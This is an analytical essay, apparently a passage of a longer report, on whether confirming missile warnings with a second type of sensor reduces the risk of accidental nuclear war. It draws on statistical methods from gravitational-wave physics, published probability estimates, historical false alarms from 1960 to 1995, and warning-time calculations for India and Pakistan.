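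To solve this, the physicists shifted the time stamps of one detector's data by multiples of a tenth of a second (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016, *GW150914*). A wave takes much less time than that to travel between the sites, so a real wave's two signals no longer line up, and any pair that does appear is an accident. The 16 days of usable data allowed nearly 14 million such shifts. Each shift gave the physicists roughly another 16 days of accidental pairs, for a total of 608,000 years. None of the accidental pairs was as strong as the September signal. Because the physicists had searched three classes of signal, any of which could have produced a false positive, they divided by three and put the false-alarm rate below one in 203,000 years.

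This rate alone does not give the probability that the signal was real, which also depends on prior assumptions, as Abbott and colleagues point out. The same is true of missile warning. Their second-strongest candidate, from October 2015, had a false-alarm rate of one per 2.3 years. Noise had a 2 percent chance of producing such an event during the search, which they considered too high to claim a detection.

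A warning command could apply the method to its logs. Suppose the satellites produce 100 doubtful reports a year and the radars 50, and crews count a radar report as a match if it comes within ten minutes after a satellite report. Chance alone would produce a match about once every ten years. Analysts could shift a year of radar logs against the satellite logs one day at a time, generate about 35 accidental matches, and check how many also agreed on the launch point. This would require two sensors but no real attack. It is hard even in astronomy to tell whether a signal in a single detector came from space or from Earth, according to *Ameliorating transient noise bursts in gravitational-wave searches for intermediate-mass black holes* (2024).

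The difference in physics between a satellite and a radar would not prevent the use of time shifts. *A Joint Search for Gravitational Wave Bursts with AURIGA and LIGO* (2007) describes time shifts between LIGO and an Italian detector of a different design. The serious limitation is that a time shift separates alarms that a shared fault would produce together. LIGO once had two detectors at its Washington site, and *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* (2009) warns that shifting one against the other underestimates their false coincidences. For the same reason, *Search for gravitational waves from binary black hole inspirals in LIGO data* does not shift those two against each other.

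Physicists have to check separately for causes that could affect both detectors. About 60 lightning strikes occurred worldwide in the same second as the 2015 signal, according to *Characterization of transient noise in Advanced LIGO* (2016). Instruments at both sites showed that the magnetic disturbance from lightning was at least 1,000 times too weak to explain the signal. Warning satellites and radars are also far apart, but their reports reach the same command posts and may pass through the same computers, so in that respect they are more like the two detectors in Washington than the pair that made the discovery.

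The 608,000 years of shifted data rearrange the same 16 days, so they are not equivalent to 608,000 years of watching. *On the background estimation by time slides* (Wąs, Bizouard and colleagues, 2009) shows that beyond some point more shifts no longer improve the estimate, especially when one detector produces many more signals than the other. A computer fault that happens once in ten years would probably not appear in a year of warning logs. The logs would also mostly describe peacetime, while in a crisis crews may be quicker to report and an enemy may be jamming or imitating signals.

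### Marsh's estimate of a double false alarm

In her master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), US Navy lieutenant Marsh estimated how often the American system would produce a double false alarm. She used NORAD's records of its conferences from 1977 to 1983. Conferences about possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, which Marsh attributed to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and changed rules for calling a conference. NORAD held only six threat assessment conferences, the next level up, with two each in 1978, 1979 and 1980. Marsh counted all six as false alarms and put the average at one a year, though it was slightly lower over the full seven years.

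If a president were willing to launch on a report from one type of sensor, an accidental war could become possible about once a year. Marsh called one year the minimum expected wait, because a false alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the president.

In Marsh's calculation, requiring dual phenomenology made false confirmation of an attack very rare. She assumed that two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to carry out a launch order. With a 30-minute missile flight, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. She also assumed that false alarms followed a Poisson process, meaning they were independent and occurred at a constant average rate. The chance of a second alarm in time was 27 minutes divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051, which gives one double false alarm in 19,467 years. For submarine-launched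 missiles, the second alarm would have to begin within nine minutes, which gives one in about 58,400 years.

Marsh's figure is cautious in one way, since she counted any two false alarms, even from the same type of sensor. But the assumption that false alarms are independent matters far more. If only one in 100 of the annual false alarms came from a fault that affected both types of sensor, a double false alarm would occur about once a century. Her own evidence makes such a fault plausible. She says the sensor sites displayed no launch in any of the six cases. This conflicts with Hart and Goldwater's account that one conference concerned a real Soviet missile, but it suggests that at least some of the errors arose after the data left the sensors, where a single computer might handle data from both types.

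### From false alarms to the risk of war

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) reached a much more alarming conclusion from NORAD data, estimating that under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Much of the gap comes from what they counted as false alarms. Marsh reports that Sennott and Crissey had earlier treated every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, which became dangerous if officers took too long to resolve it.

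Barrett and colleagues combined both kinds of conference in a model of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, which one side starts because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together to produce a disaster. For each route to war, they multiplied the rate of false alarms by the chance that officers would bring in the president and the chance that the president would launch, then added the results. An alarm generally needed support from both satellites and radar to lead to war in quiet times, but an unresolved alarm from one type of sensor could be enough during a crisis.

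Barrett and colleagues used NORAD's figures for 1977–83 for both countries and assumed the rates had hardly changed since. They treated 2 percent as the most likely annual chance of a serious crisis, with each crisis lasting 13 to 30 days. They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The average annual probability of inadvertent war was 2 percent and the median was 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

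These results depend heavily on how a leader would react, and there is almost no evidence about that. The model's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) lists one case from quiet times, in 1995, when Russia's leader considered responding to a Norwegian research rocket but did not launch. For an event that has not happened in *n* opportunities, Barrett and colleagues used a formula that gives an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2). The average chance of launching was therefore one in three in quiet times and, because they had no cases from a crisis, one in two in a crisis. The absence of an inadvertent war is also a weak test, since they calculate that 37 years without one would rule out only an annual probability above about 8 percent.

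A probability of 2 percent a year is equivalent to one war in 50 years, while Marsh expected one double false alarm in 19,467 years. The results differ partly because Barrett and colleagues included Russia, crises and nuclear terrorism, and partly because they interpreted the same six conferences differently. Marsh treated them as single false alarms and calculated how rarely two would overlap. Barrett and colleagues assumed that in threat assessment conferences a second type of sensor had normally supported the first, so in their model double false alarms had already happened several times. Marsh's reading is closer to the record, since she reports that NORAD did not obtain confirmation in any of the six cases. Barrett and colleagues' result is therefore probably too high on this point, although, like Marsh, they assumed that separate events are uncorrelated, which could make it too low.

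The time available to resolve an alarm also has a large effect. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the most likely average time to resolve a possible threat was 3.5 minutes, with a few alarms taking much longer. In their model, an American president acting on one sensor's report of an intercontinental missile would have roughly 20 minutes, after which about 0.3 percent of alarms would still be unresolved. For a submarine-launched missile, the president would have a little over three minutes, and about 40 percent of alarms would still be unresolved. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median annual probability of war in the model would fall from 0.9 percent to 0.3 percent.

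## What past false alarms show about confirmation

How much a second type of sensor helps depends on where false alarms come from. Some start when a sensor picks up something harmless that looks like a missile. Others start downstream, in the computers, communication lines and displays between the sensors and the people who assess the warning. A second type of sensor can expose a sensor error, but a downstream fault can make every sensor appear to report an attack. Officers then have to check the raw sensor data to find the fault.

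Five alarms between 1960 and 1995 left enough of a record to test this.

| Alarm | Cause | What the other type of sensor could show | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, October 1960 | Radar echo from the Moon | Nothing, because no infrared warning satellite was working | Officers soon recognised the error, but it is unclear how |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test data on a live display | Satellites and radars were both working and detected no missiles | Raw sensor data, in six to eight minutes |
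| NORAD, June 1980 | Failed computer chip | Satellites and radars were both working and detected no missiles | Raw sensor data and inconsistent numbers, within minutes |
| Soviet satellite, September 1983 | Probably sunlight reflected from clouds | Radars could not have detected missiles for about 15 minutes | An officer's judgement |
| Russian radars, January 1995 | A real research rocket | Satellites watched the American missile fields but not the sea off Norway | The rocket's path and probably the satellite data, in about ten minutes |

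### An echo from the Moon

On October 5, 1960, the new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles after detecting the Moon rising over Norway. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites the Union of Concerned Scientists for the claim that NORAD went to its highest level of alert, whereas the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) states that officers quickly understood that the report was false.

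The Moon is about 384,000 km away, so a radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back. An echo from a missile 5,000 km away returns in about a thirtieth of a second. A warning radar sends out many pulses a second, and if its computer matches each echo to the latest pulse, the Moon can look like a much closer object.

The United States had no infrared warning satellite in service to check the report against. Such a satellite would have exposed the error at once, because satellites normally detect a launch before radars do. A second radar pointing at the Moon would have picked up the same echo.

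### Test data on a live display

On the morning of November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, but according to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow moved to the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation had not reproduced the failure. The cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

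In a memorandum to President Carter, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described how officers had checked the warning. Odom forwarded the memorandum within the White House (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but working radars had detected no missiles and working satellites had detected no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the conflict within a minute because they received some sensor data directly, and NORAD began to find inconsistencies at about the same time. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data was live for three minutes and NORAD took eight to rule out an attack.

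The direct lines were important because a single fault had apparently produced false reports that appeared to come from both types of sensor. Forden and colleagues say the scenario simulated all the signals of a Soviet first strike. An officer who could see only NORAD's display would probably have seen satellite and radar reports that agreed. Because of this common-cause failure, the simulated attack would have met the standard of dual phenomenology on that display.

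Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off before the alarm ended, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. But Forden and colleagues say that missile crews received the warning, strapped themselves into their chairs and prepared to launch.

A famous story about this alarm is doubtful. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, wrote in his memoirs that a military assistant woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a call at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. Just before Brzezinski was going to call the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive linked the story to November 9, but Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts that alarm shortly before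 9 a.m. Either the calls concerned a different alarm or someone misremembered them.

### A chip that turned zeros into twos

The June 1980 false alarm came from a fault in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD continuously sent a test message to check that the lines were open. Hart and Goldwater explain that this message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would appear. A faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

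A six-second version of the error on May 28 had shown 2,020 missiles at SAC and 9,000 at the Pentagon's backup command post. The longer one began at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and then, within seconds, 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose own display was clear because it received its data by another route. The Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives the times of what followed:

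- In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- After six minutes, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles that the northern radars had supposedly detected.
- After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.
- After 32 minutes, officers ended the threat assessment conference.

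Officers had concluded within minutes that the warning was false. The numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts received different numbers. Above all, the sensors had detected nothing. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, notes that these sensors included the PAVE PAWS radars with direct lines to the command posts.

The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent data directly to all four main command posts, while the other radars sent theirs only to NORAD. SAC could therefore check a report of submarine-launched missiles against both types of sensor by itself. When its display indicated that the northern radars had detected 2,020 missiles, SAC could look at the satellite data but had to ask NORAD what those radars had actually detected. NORAD, in turn, had no display of the messages it was sending to the other command posts.

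The false numbers came back on June 6, while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the fault. NORAD had installed a program to catch the error, but it did not catch it immediately. SAC's crews started their engines again, and their alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer, added a display of its outgoing messages and removed the missile counts from the test message. SAC's duty officers had previously had to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but under most conditions they now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

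Checking the sensor data can expose a false alarm only if that data is genuine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two tests that March in which simulated data entered the system as real. In one, the computer of a new PAVE PAWS radar processed a simulated target as a real one. In the other, an operator at the satellite ground station in Australia set a switch incorrectly. Officers recognised the second error immediately, partly because the organisers had notified everybody about the test 72 hours earlier. Without that notice, an officer checking the satellite data might have found false launches there too, and would have needed the radars to contradict them.

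### Sunlight on clouds

*False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the Soviet alarm of September 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of January 1995 as the two most prominent early-warning events. In both cases, it is hard to establish what the other sensors contributed.

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow where crews checked warnings from Soviet infrared satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Forden and colleagues reconstructed the probable cause from the orbit of the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382. Soviet designers had made their satellites view the American missile fields at a shallow angle, across the edge of the Earth, so that a missile would stand out against black space for most of its climb and sunlight reflected from clouds would have to pass through a lot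 of air. That night, close to the equinox, the Sun, the missile fields in Montana and the satellite were in line. High clouds, with little air above them to absorb the light, could have reflected it into the sensors.

The Soviet Union also had ground radars, but accounts differ on whether they influenced the decision. Some say Petrov doubted the alarm partly because the radars had not confirmed it. Forden and colleagues mention no radar report that night. By their figures, the radars could not have detected missiles from Montana until about halfway through the flight. If Petrov decided in the first few minutes, the lack of a radar detection was not yet evidence of a false alarm. It would have become strong evidence if he and his superiors had waited.

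Petrov said he judged the alarm false because of the number of missiles. Forden quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Petrov had learned to expect a massive American strike, so by Bayes' rule a report of five missiles was weak evidence of an attack, and might even have been evidence against one. His argument was reasonable, but it depended on an assumption about American plans and on luck, because the clouds happened to produce only five signals. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the system had reported hundreds. The argument would also be much weaker against an enemy with a small arsenal, for whom five missiles might be a serious attack.

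It is uncertain how much depended on Petrov. Forden says Petrov refused to pass the alarm to his superiors. But Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov's later account suggests that officers there were calling him for more information.

The next year the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic. It viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so at least one satellite would always be free of reflections. This dealt with the known error faster than a radar could, because the second satellite would detect a real launch at about the same time as the first. But a second infrared view gives less protection than a radar against errors that nobody has thought of.

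### A rocket that was really there

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian early-warning radars detected it and apparently raised an alarm that reached President Boris Yeltsin. He announced the next day that he had for the first time activated his "nuclear football", the device that connects the president with his military advisers.

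The radars had correctly detected a rocket but could not identify its type. According to Forden and colleagues, it looked much like an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. The spent third stage rose into the radars' view behind the rest of the rocket, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage had about the speed and altitude of a Trident's second stage, and the rocket dropped its nose cone at a similar height.

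The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that land-based American missiles would take to Moscow. Russian officers may have feared that it carried a warhead meant to blind their radars. Postol (2022), in *A Route to Armageddon*, explains that X-rays from a nuclear explosion in space would strip electrons from air 60 to 80 km up, and that this air would absorb radar signals. This could hide the sky behind the explosion from a radar for tens of minutes.

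Russia had a full set of nine infrared satellites in long elliptical orbits, enough to watch the American land-based missile fields around the clock. They did not reliably cover Trident launches from the Atlantic or the Pacific, and neither satellites nor radars covered one approach from the Pacific. Russia therefore could not use the satellites to check the radar report about the rocket itself. It could use them to see that no large attack from the American missile fields was following the rocket, which made a blinding attack much less plausible.

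Forden and colleagues conclude that the Russians almost certainly knew this, and Forden is equally confident in his own article. Postol also stresses that the satellite network was complete. But these accounts share authors and infer what Russian leaders knew from what their satellites could detect. Podvig (2005), in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, notes that Russia has never officially disclosed the details. He adds that the Russian military insisted the system had worked exactly as it should, stopping the alarm at the right time.

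Forden and colleagues cite a report that the Russians tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point. This fits the flight plan in Postol's slides, in which the fourth stage ignited 74 seconds after launch and the rocket reached its highest point, 1,383 km, after 698 seconds. The radar track may have been enough to end the alert. The launch organisers had given advance notice, but it evidently did not prevent the alarm.

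A satellite covering the sea off Norway would also have detected the rocket, so it would not have shown that this alarm was false. Officers could recognise the rocket as harmless only from its path, the absence of other launches or the notification.

The satellites' help did not last. By 2000, according to Forden and colleagues, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that they could work for at most 17 hours a day. A similar rocket launched at a random time would then have had at least a 29 percent chance of arriving when no satellite was watching the American missile fields.

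### Sagan's objection to redundancy

The 1979 alarm largely reassured Brown. He told Carter that the redundant warning paths had given officers what they needed to decide correctly, and that the system corrected errors before they became dangerous. The political scientist Scott Sagan disputed this kind of reassurance in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He argued that extra safeguards complicate a system, so its parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Safeguards can also, he argued, make officials too confident that the system is safe.

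Several of the American alarms support the first part of the argument. The message that carried the false numbers in June 1980 was sent only to check that the lines were working. The false attack in 1979 and both errors in March 1980 came from tests, one of them a test of an additional radar. The June 6 alarm came from the search for the cause of the June 3 alarm. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer system for testing but did not get the money. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* reports that NORAD has since built an off-site facility to keep test data away from the live system.

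There is also evidence of false confidence. On March 14, 1980, Hartinger wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the 1979 alarm, although test data had again entered the system as real just eight days earlier. After the June alarms, Brown told Carter that his confidence in the computer system had weakened further.

Sagan also thought the alarms could have turned out worse. The National Security Archive cites his example of a false alarm that coincides with a Soviet missile test. The satellites would then have detected real launches, so the raw data would no longer have clearly contradicted the display. In Sagan's view, officials found it easier to blame a cheap chip or one person's mistake than the design of the system.

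Hart and Goldwater defended the system by arguing that people had correctly evaluated the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. This is true of the alarms they studied, but Sagan is concerned about an error that people might not catch. A better reply is that the alarms involved two different kinds of redundancy. The faults arose mostly in shared computers and test equipment, while the satellites and radars that exposed them had separate lines to the command posts. If a government launches only when both types of sensor report an attack, a false alarm from an additional sensor cannot cause a launch by itself.

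The reply is less convincing for the precautions that commanders take before an attack is confirmed. In 1979 and 1980 they launched fighters and command aircraft and had bomber crews start their engines. More sensors could mean more of these alerts, and the other side may notice them. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked whether the Soviet Union might respond to an American alert with one of its own, starting a chain reaction, and a Pentagon official could not assure them that it would not. Sagan's objection is therefore strong against shared equipment and against precautions taken on a single report, but much weaker against a second type of sensor with its own communications, provided that leaders wait for both types to report an attack.

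### How far five cases can go

Nobody launched a missile after any of these alarms, but this may show either that the checks work or that both countries were lucky. The Hudson Institute notes that Sagan called this "the catch 22 of close calls." Five cases are too few to settle the question, and in only two of them, those of 1979 and 1980, did officers have two working types of sensor that should both have detected the supposed missiles. Even if both types gave false warnings in half of all such alarms, there would be a one in four chance of two alarms in a row in which they did not both do so.

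The public record is also incomplete. Barrett and colleagues say that little data is available on how often American officers have held warning conferences, or on the Soviet and Russian equivalents. The public did not learn of the alarm of May 28, 1980 for more than 30 years. In 2000, some Russians still denied that their country had ever had a false alarm. Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. Nobody outside these governments knows how many other false alarms there were, so researchers cannot calculate a rate from the known cases.

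Officers might also judge the same evidence differently in a crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that low tension in 1979 helped make officers sceptical from the start. The 1983 alarm came at a much tenser time, but Petrov apparently decided before a second type of sensor could help him. None of the five false alarms therefore shows whether leaders who already expected an attack would trust a second sensor that detected nothing.

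False alarms also provide no direct evidence of how the system would perform in a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion after officers had dismissed the data in June 1980, and asked whether crews could have coped if a real attack had followed. Brown wanted to ensure that repeated false alarms did not lead people to ignore a real warning. Officers who have learned to dismiss doubtful reports quickly may be less likely to act on a false alarm but slower to recognise a real attack that begins in an unexpected way.

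The cases show that a state with one type of sensor can protect itself against some errors. If its leaders have a direct line to the sensor, they can compare its data with the command centre's display and expose faults like those in NORAD's computers in 1979 and 1980. The line would not have helped with the Moon echo or the sunlit clouds, because those errors were already in the raw data.

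## Whether a second report can arrive in time

A second type of sensor could have shown that the Moon echo and the sunlit clouds were not missiles, but a contradicting report prevents a mistake only if it arrives before leaders act. In September 1983, Soviet radars could not have shown that the satellite warning was false for about 15 minutes, and a missile fired at a neighbouring country may land in half that time. *Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) calculates the timing for India and Pakistan, and the same method gives rough estimates for North Korea and Iran.

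### Flight time over short distances

Free flight takes up most of a ballistic missile's journey. For the distances that matter in South Asia, Mian and colleagues estimate its length with a simple formula:

T = 2R√θ ÷ V_esc

T is the time in free flight, R is the Earth's radius (6,370 km), and V_esc is the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity (11.18 km/s). The angle θ, in radians, is the distance to the target divided by R.

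The formula treats the ground as flat, so T is the distance divided by the missile's horizontal speed. A missile needs the least speed to reach its target if it is climbing at 45 degrees when the engine stops. That least speed is V_esc√(θ/2), which makes the horizontal speed V_esc√θ ÷ 2. Dividing the distance, Rθ, by the horizontal speed gives the formula.

The Pakistani air base at Sargodha is 581 km from New Delhi, so θ is about 0.091 and free flight lasts about 345 seconds. With a minute each for powered flight and re-entry, the total is about eight minutes. A missile from the Indian air base at Agra to Lahore, 608 km away, would take about as long. One of the longest routes that Mian and colleagues consider, the 2,000 km from near Karachi to Thiruvananthapuram in southern India, would take about 13 minutes.

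The free-flight time in seconds is about 14.3 times the square root of the distance in kilometres, so it shrinks more slowly than distance. Sargodha to New Delhi is only about 7 percent of the typical range of an American or Soviet intercontinental missile, but the flight takes about a quarter as long. The formula treats the ground as flat, which introduces little error. The result is off by about ten seconds for Sargodha to New Delhi, and at 2,000 km it is 645 seconds, compared with 701 from the full equations. The Earth's rotation changes the Sargodha to New Delhi flight by only about 12 seconds.

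### Flattened trajectories

An attacker can reduce warning by using a missile with more speed than the distance requires and sending it along a lower path, called a depressed trajectory. More of the missile's speed then goes into horizontal motion.

Mian and colleagues simulated a missile with roughly the range of Pakistan's Ghauri and an engine that burned for 95 seconds. On its longest flight, the missile was climbing at 37.5 degrees when the engine stopped, rose to 250 km and covered 1,082 km in 556 seconds. When they lowered the angle to 11.4 degrees, it rose to only 54 km and covered 611 km in 312 seconds. Flattening the path cuts a flight of about 600 km from eight minutes to just over five.

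The attacker gives up nearly half the missile's range and some accuracy, though a small loss of accuracy hardly matters against a capital city. The missile also spends longer in dense air. Gronlund and Wright's *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* (1992) had already examined the stresses, heating and loss of accuracy for submarine-launched missiles. Mian and colleagues did not calculate the heating, but expected a thin protective layer on the nose to be enough. Five minutes is a reasonable worst case for planning, although it comes from a simulation rather than a flight test.

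### When a radar detects the missile

Mian and colleagues calculated what Green Pine, an Israeli radar that India had bought, could detect from the Indian air base at Ambala, 437 km from Sargodha. At that distance, the Earth's curvature hides everything below an altitude of about 15 km. A warning radar also can't search down to the horizon, because echoes from the ground would drown out the missile's. Mian and colleagues assumed that the beam could point no lower than three degrees, the limit for the American PAVE PAWS radars. This raises the lowest visible altitude above Sargodha to 38 km.

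The missile flies towards the radar as it climbs, so it comes into view at a slightly lower altitude, 30.5 km, 87 seconds after launch. A radar to one side of the flight path might detect it later. By the same geometry, a radar would never detect a missile that stayed below 54 km and more than about 560 km away. A country that fears flattened trajectories therefore needs several radars near its border instead of one powerful radar far inland.

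The missile must also return a strong enough echo. Its radar cross-section measures how much of the radar's energy it reflects back, expressed as an area. This depends on the missile's size, its shape, the angle from which the radar detects it and the radar's wavelength. For their model radar, Mian and colleagues calculated these detection ranges:

| Target | Radar cross-section | Detection range |
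|---|---|---|
| Warhead, nose towards the radar | 0.01 m² | 229 km |
| Warhead, from the side | 1 m² | 725 km |
| Whole missile in powered flight, from the side | 100 m² | 2,292 km |

The radar cross-section varies 10,000-fold, but the detection range varies only tenfold, because the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The pulse spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. Doubling the detection range for the same target would take 16 times the power.

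Most of Green Pine's specifications were secret, so Mian and colleagues based their model partly on PAVE PAWS and the Patriot air-defence radar. An error in these assumptions would hardly affect the time of first detection. After 87 seconds the engine is still burning and the whole missile is less than 400 km away, so even a much weaker radar would detect it as soon as it cleared the horizon. The assumptions matter more a few seconds later, because a warhead that separates when the engine stops and points straight at Ambala will be too far away for the radar to detect in an ordinary search. The radar would have to concentrate its beam on the warhead's expected position or follow the empty rocket body.

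A single echo could also come from birds, weather or electronic noise. Mian and colleagues note that a radar at a typical setting detects 90 percent of targets and has a one in ten million chance, on each test, of mistaking noise for a target. Their model radar would test several hundred thousand combinations of direction and distance every four seconds. By a rough calculation, noise alone would produce a false echo every minute or two. Mian and colleagues allow about 20 seconds, or five scans, to establish that the object is a missile and work out where it is going.

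The clock for a flattened flight from Sargodha to New Delhi is then roughly as follows:

| Event | Seconds after launch | Seconds before impact |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite, if India had one, could detect the missile | 30–60 | 250–280 |
| The radar at Ambala detects the missile | 87 | 225 |
| The engine stops | 95 | 217 |
| The radar has an adequate track | about 110 | about 200 |
| The warhead lands | 312 | 0 |

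On the ordinary eight-minute trajectory, the same steps would leave nearly six minutes.

### Why a satellite gains so little

An infrared warning satellite can detect a missile once it rises above the clouds. Mian and colleagues estimate that this takes 30 to 60 seconds, so the satellite would report the missile only 30 to 60 seconds before the radar at Ambala.

Between the United States and Russia, a satellite reports a launch several minutes before radar does, because the radars are thousands of kilometres from the launch sites. In South Asia, a satellite takes about as long to report a launch, but a radar can be close enough to the launch site to report it almost as soon as the satellite does.

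In the newspaper article *When early warning is no warning*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004) went further and wrote that a satellite would in effect give warning no earlier than a radar. That slightly overstates their own result, since even 30 seconds would add noticeably to the radar's 200. But a government could use those extra seconds to decide only if it acted on the satellite's report alone. If it waited for the radar to confirm the attack, it would have about 200 seconds, the same as without the satellite.

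### The case against building a warning system

The procedures of the two Cold War powers show how little can be done in 200 seconds. Mian and colleagues use Bruce Blair's reconstruction, in which NORAD's commander has three minutes to assess a warning and American leaders have about ten to decide. Russian leaders have three minutes to discuss and authorise a launch. If an Indian assessment took as long as NORAD's, the prime minister would have about 20 seconds left. In 1979 American officers needed six to eight minutes to dismiss the false attack on their displays, which is longer than a missile's entire flight on a flattened trajectory.

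Mian and colleagues conclude that there would be "no time at all for consultations or deliberation by decision makers", and that leaders could only trigger a response prepared in advance. Lewis reaches a similar view in *Night of Murder*, his account of the India–Pakistan crisis of February 2019. He estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and an Indian Pralay would reach Islamabad in less than six. He thinks a warning would be extremely unlikely to reach either prime minister before the missile arrived.

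If the prepared response is to ride out the attack, Mian and colleagues see no sensible way for early warning to inform the decision. If it is to launch on warning, a false alarm could start a war if it went uncorrected for only a few minutes. They also fear that having a warning system would tempt governments to adopt launch on warning, and that having two types of sensor would make leaders trust the system too much. In their 2004 article, they called on both countries to stop pursuing such systems.

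Some of the article's evidence is weaker than it looks. The article says American systems typically produced about 2,500 false alarms a year, but that figure is close to the number of routine evaluations, and the 2003 paper itself says that only about 5 percent of those needed further analysis.

The shortage of time also makes it hard to launch on warning. In the American sequence, officers need about two minutes to issue the order and crews need three more to launch the missiles. That is longer than 200 seconds, even if the president decides instantly. India or Pakistan could launch before an attack on a flattened trajectory landed only by keeping missiles ready to fire almost at once and automating or delegating the order. This is what Mian and colleagues mean by an automatic response, and it would be extremely dangerous, but it requires several deliberate choices beyond building a radar.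 They estimate that more distant targets would leave up to nine minutes, so missiles based far from the border could be launched with less extreme preparation.

Soviet history gives some support to their fear that the technology would change the policy. Soviet leaders apparently took launch on warning seriously only once their sensors were good enough. Whether Indian or Pakistani leaders would respond the same way depends on politics and cannot be worked out from flight times.

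The conclusion also leaves out uses of early warning that require no decision about retaliation. Three minutes is enough for many people to reach a shelter. After an unexplained explosion in a capital, records from working sensors could help show whether a missile had caused it. Mian and colleagues acknowledge that early warning can also direct interceptors, but they point out that the other side might mistake interceptors launched on a false alarm for a nuclear attack.

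### Two reports at almost the same time

A second report can help leaders reject a false alarm even if it adds no warning time. In the earlier example with invented error rates, an independent report from a second sensor multiplied the odds of an attack by 900, and the lack of one cut them about tenfold. Neither result depends on which sensor reports first or how long the second takes, provided its report arrives before the decision.

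Short distances make the cross-check faster. An American officer with a satellite report must wait until about ten minutes after launch before the lack of a radar detection is evidence of a false alarm. An Indian officer with a satellite and a radar at Ambala would have to wait only 30 to 60 seconds after the satellite's report, because both sensors should have detected a real missile on that route by about 110 seconds after launch. The cross-check would add no delay for India, since the radar needs those 110 seconds with or without a satellite.

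The satellite would provide less evidence than in the American case, however. If the missile became visible after 30 to 60 seconds and its engine stopped after 95, a satellite that scanned once every ten seconds would see it only about three to six times. Mian and colleagues also cite Blair's finding that solar glare often put American warning satellites out of action for several hours. A state with a single satellite would therefore sometimes have no cross-check.

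Mian and colleagues accept in their 2003 paper that satellites could reduce the risk of false alarms if they were a truly independent way of observing launches. But they question whether the reports would remain independent once staff had to analyse them together. They cite an example from Scott Sagan. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber crashed near the American warning radar at Thule. Its crew had been patrolling overhead so they could confirm the radar was intact if its communications failed. If the crash had damaged the radar, NORAD would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, and might have taken this as two separate signs of an attack.

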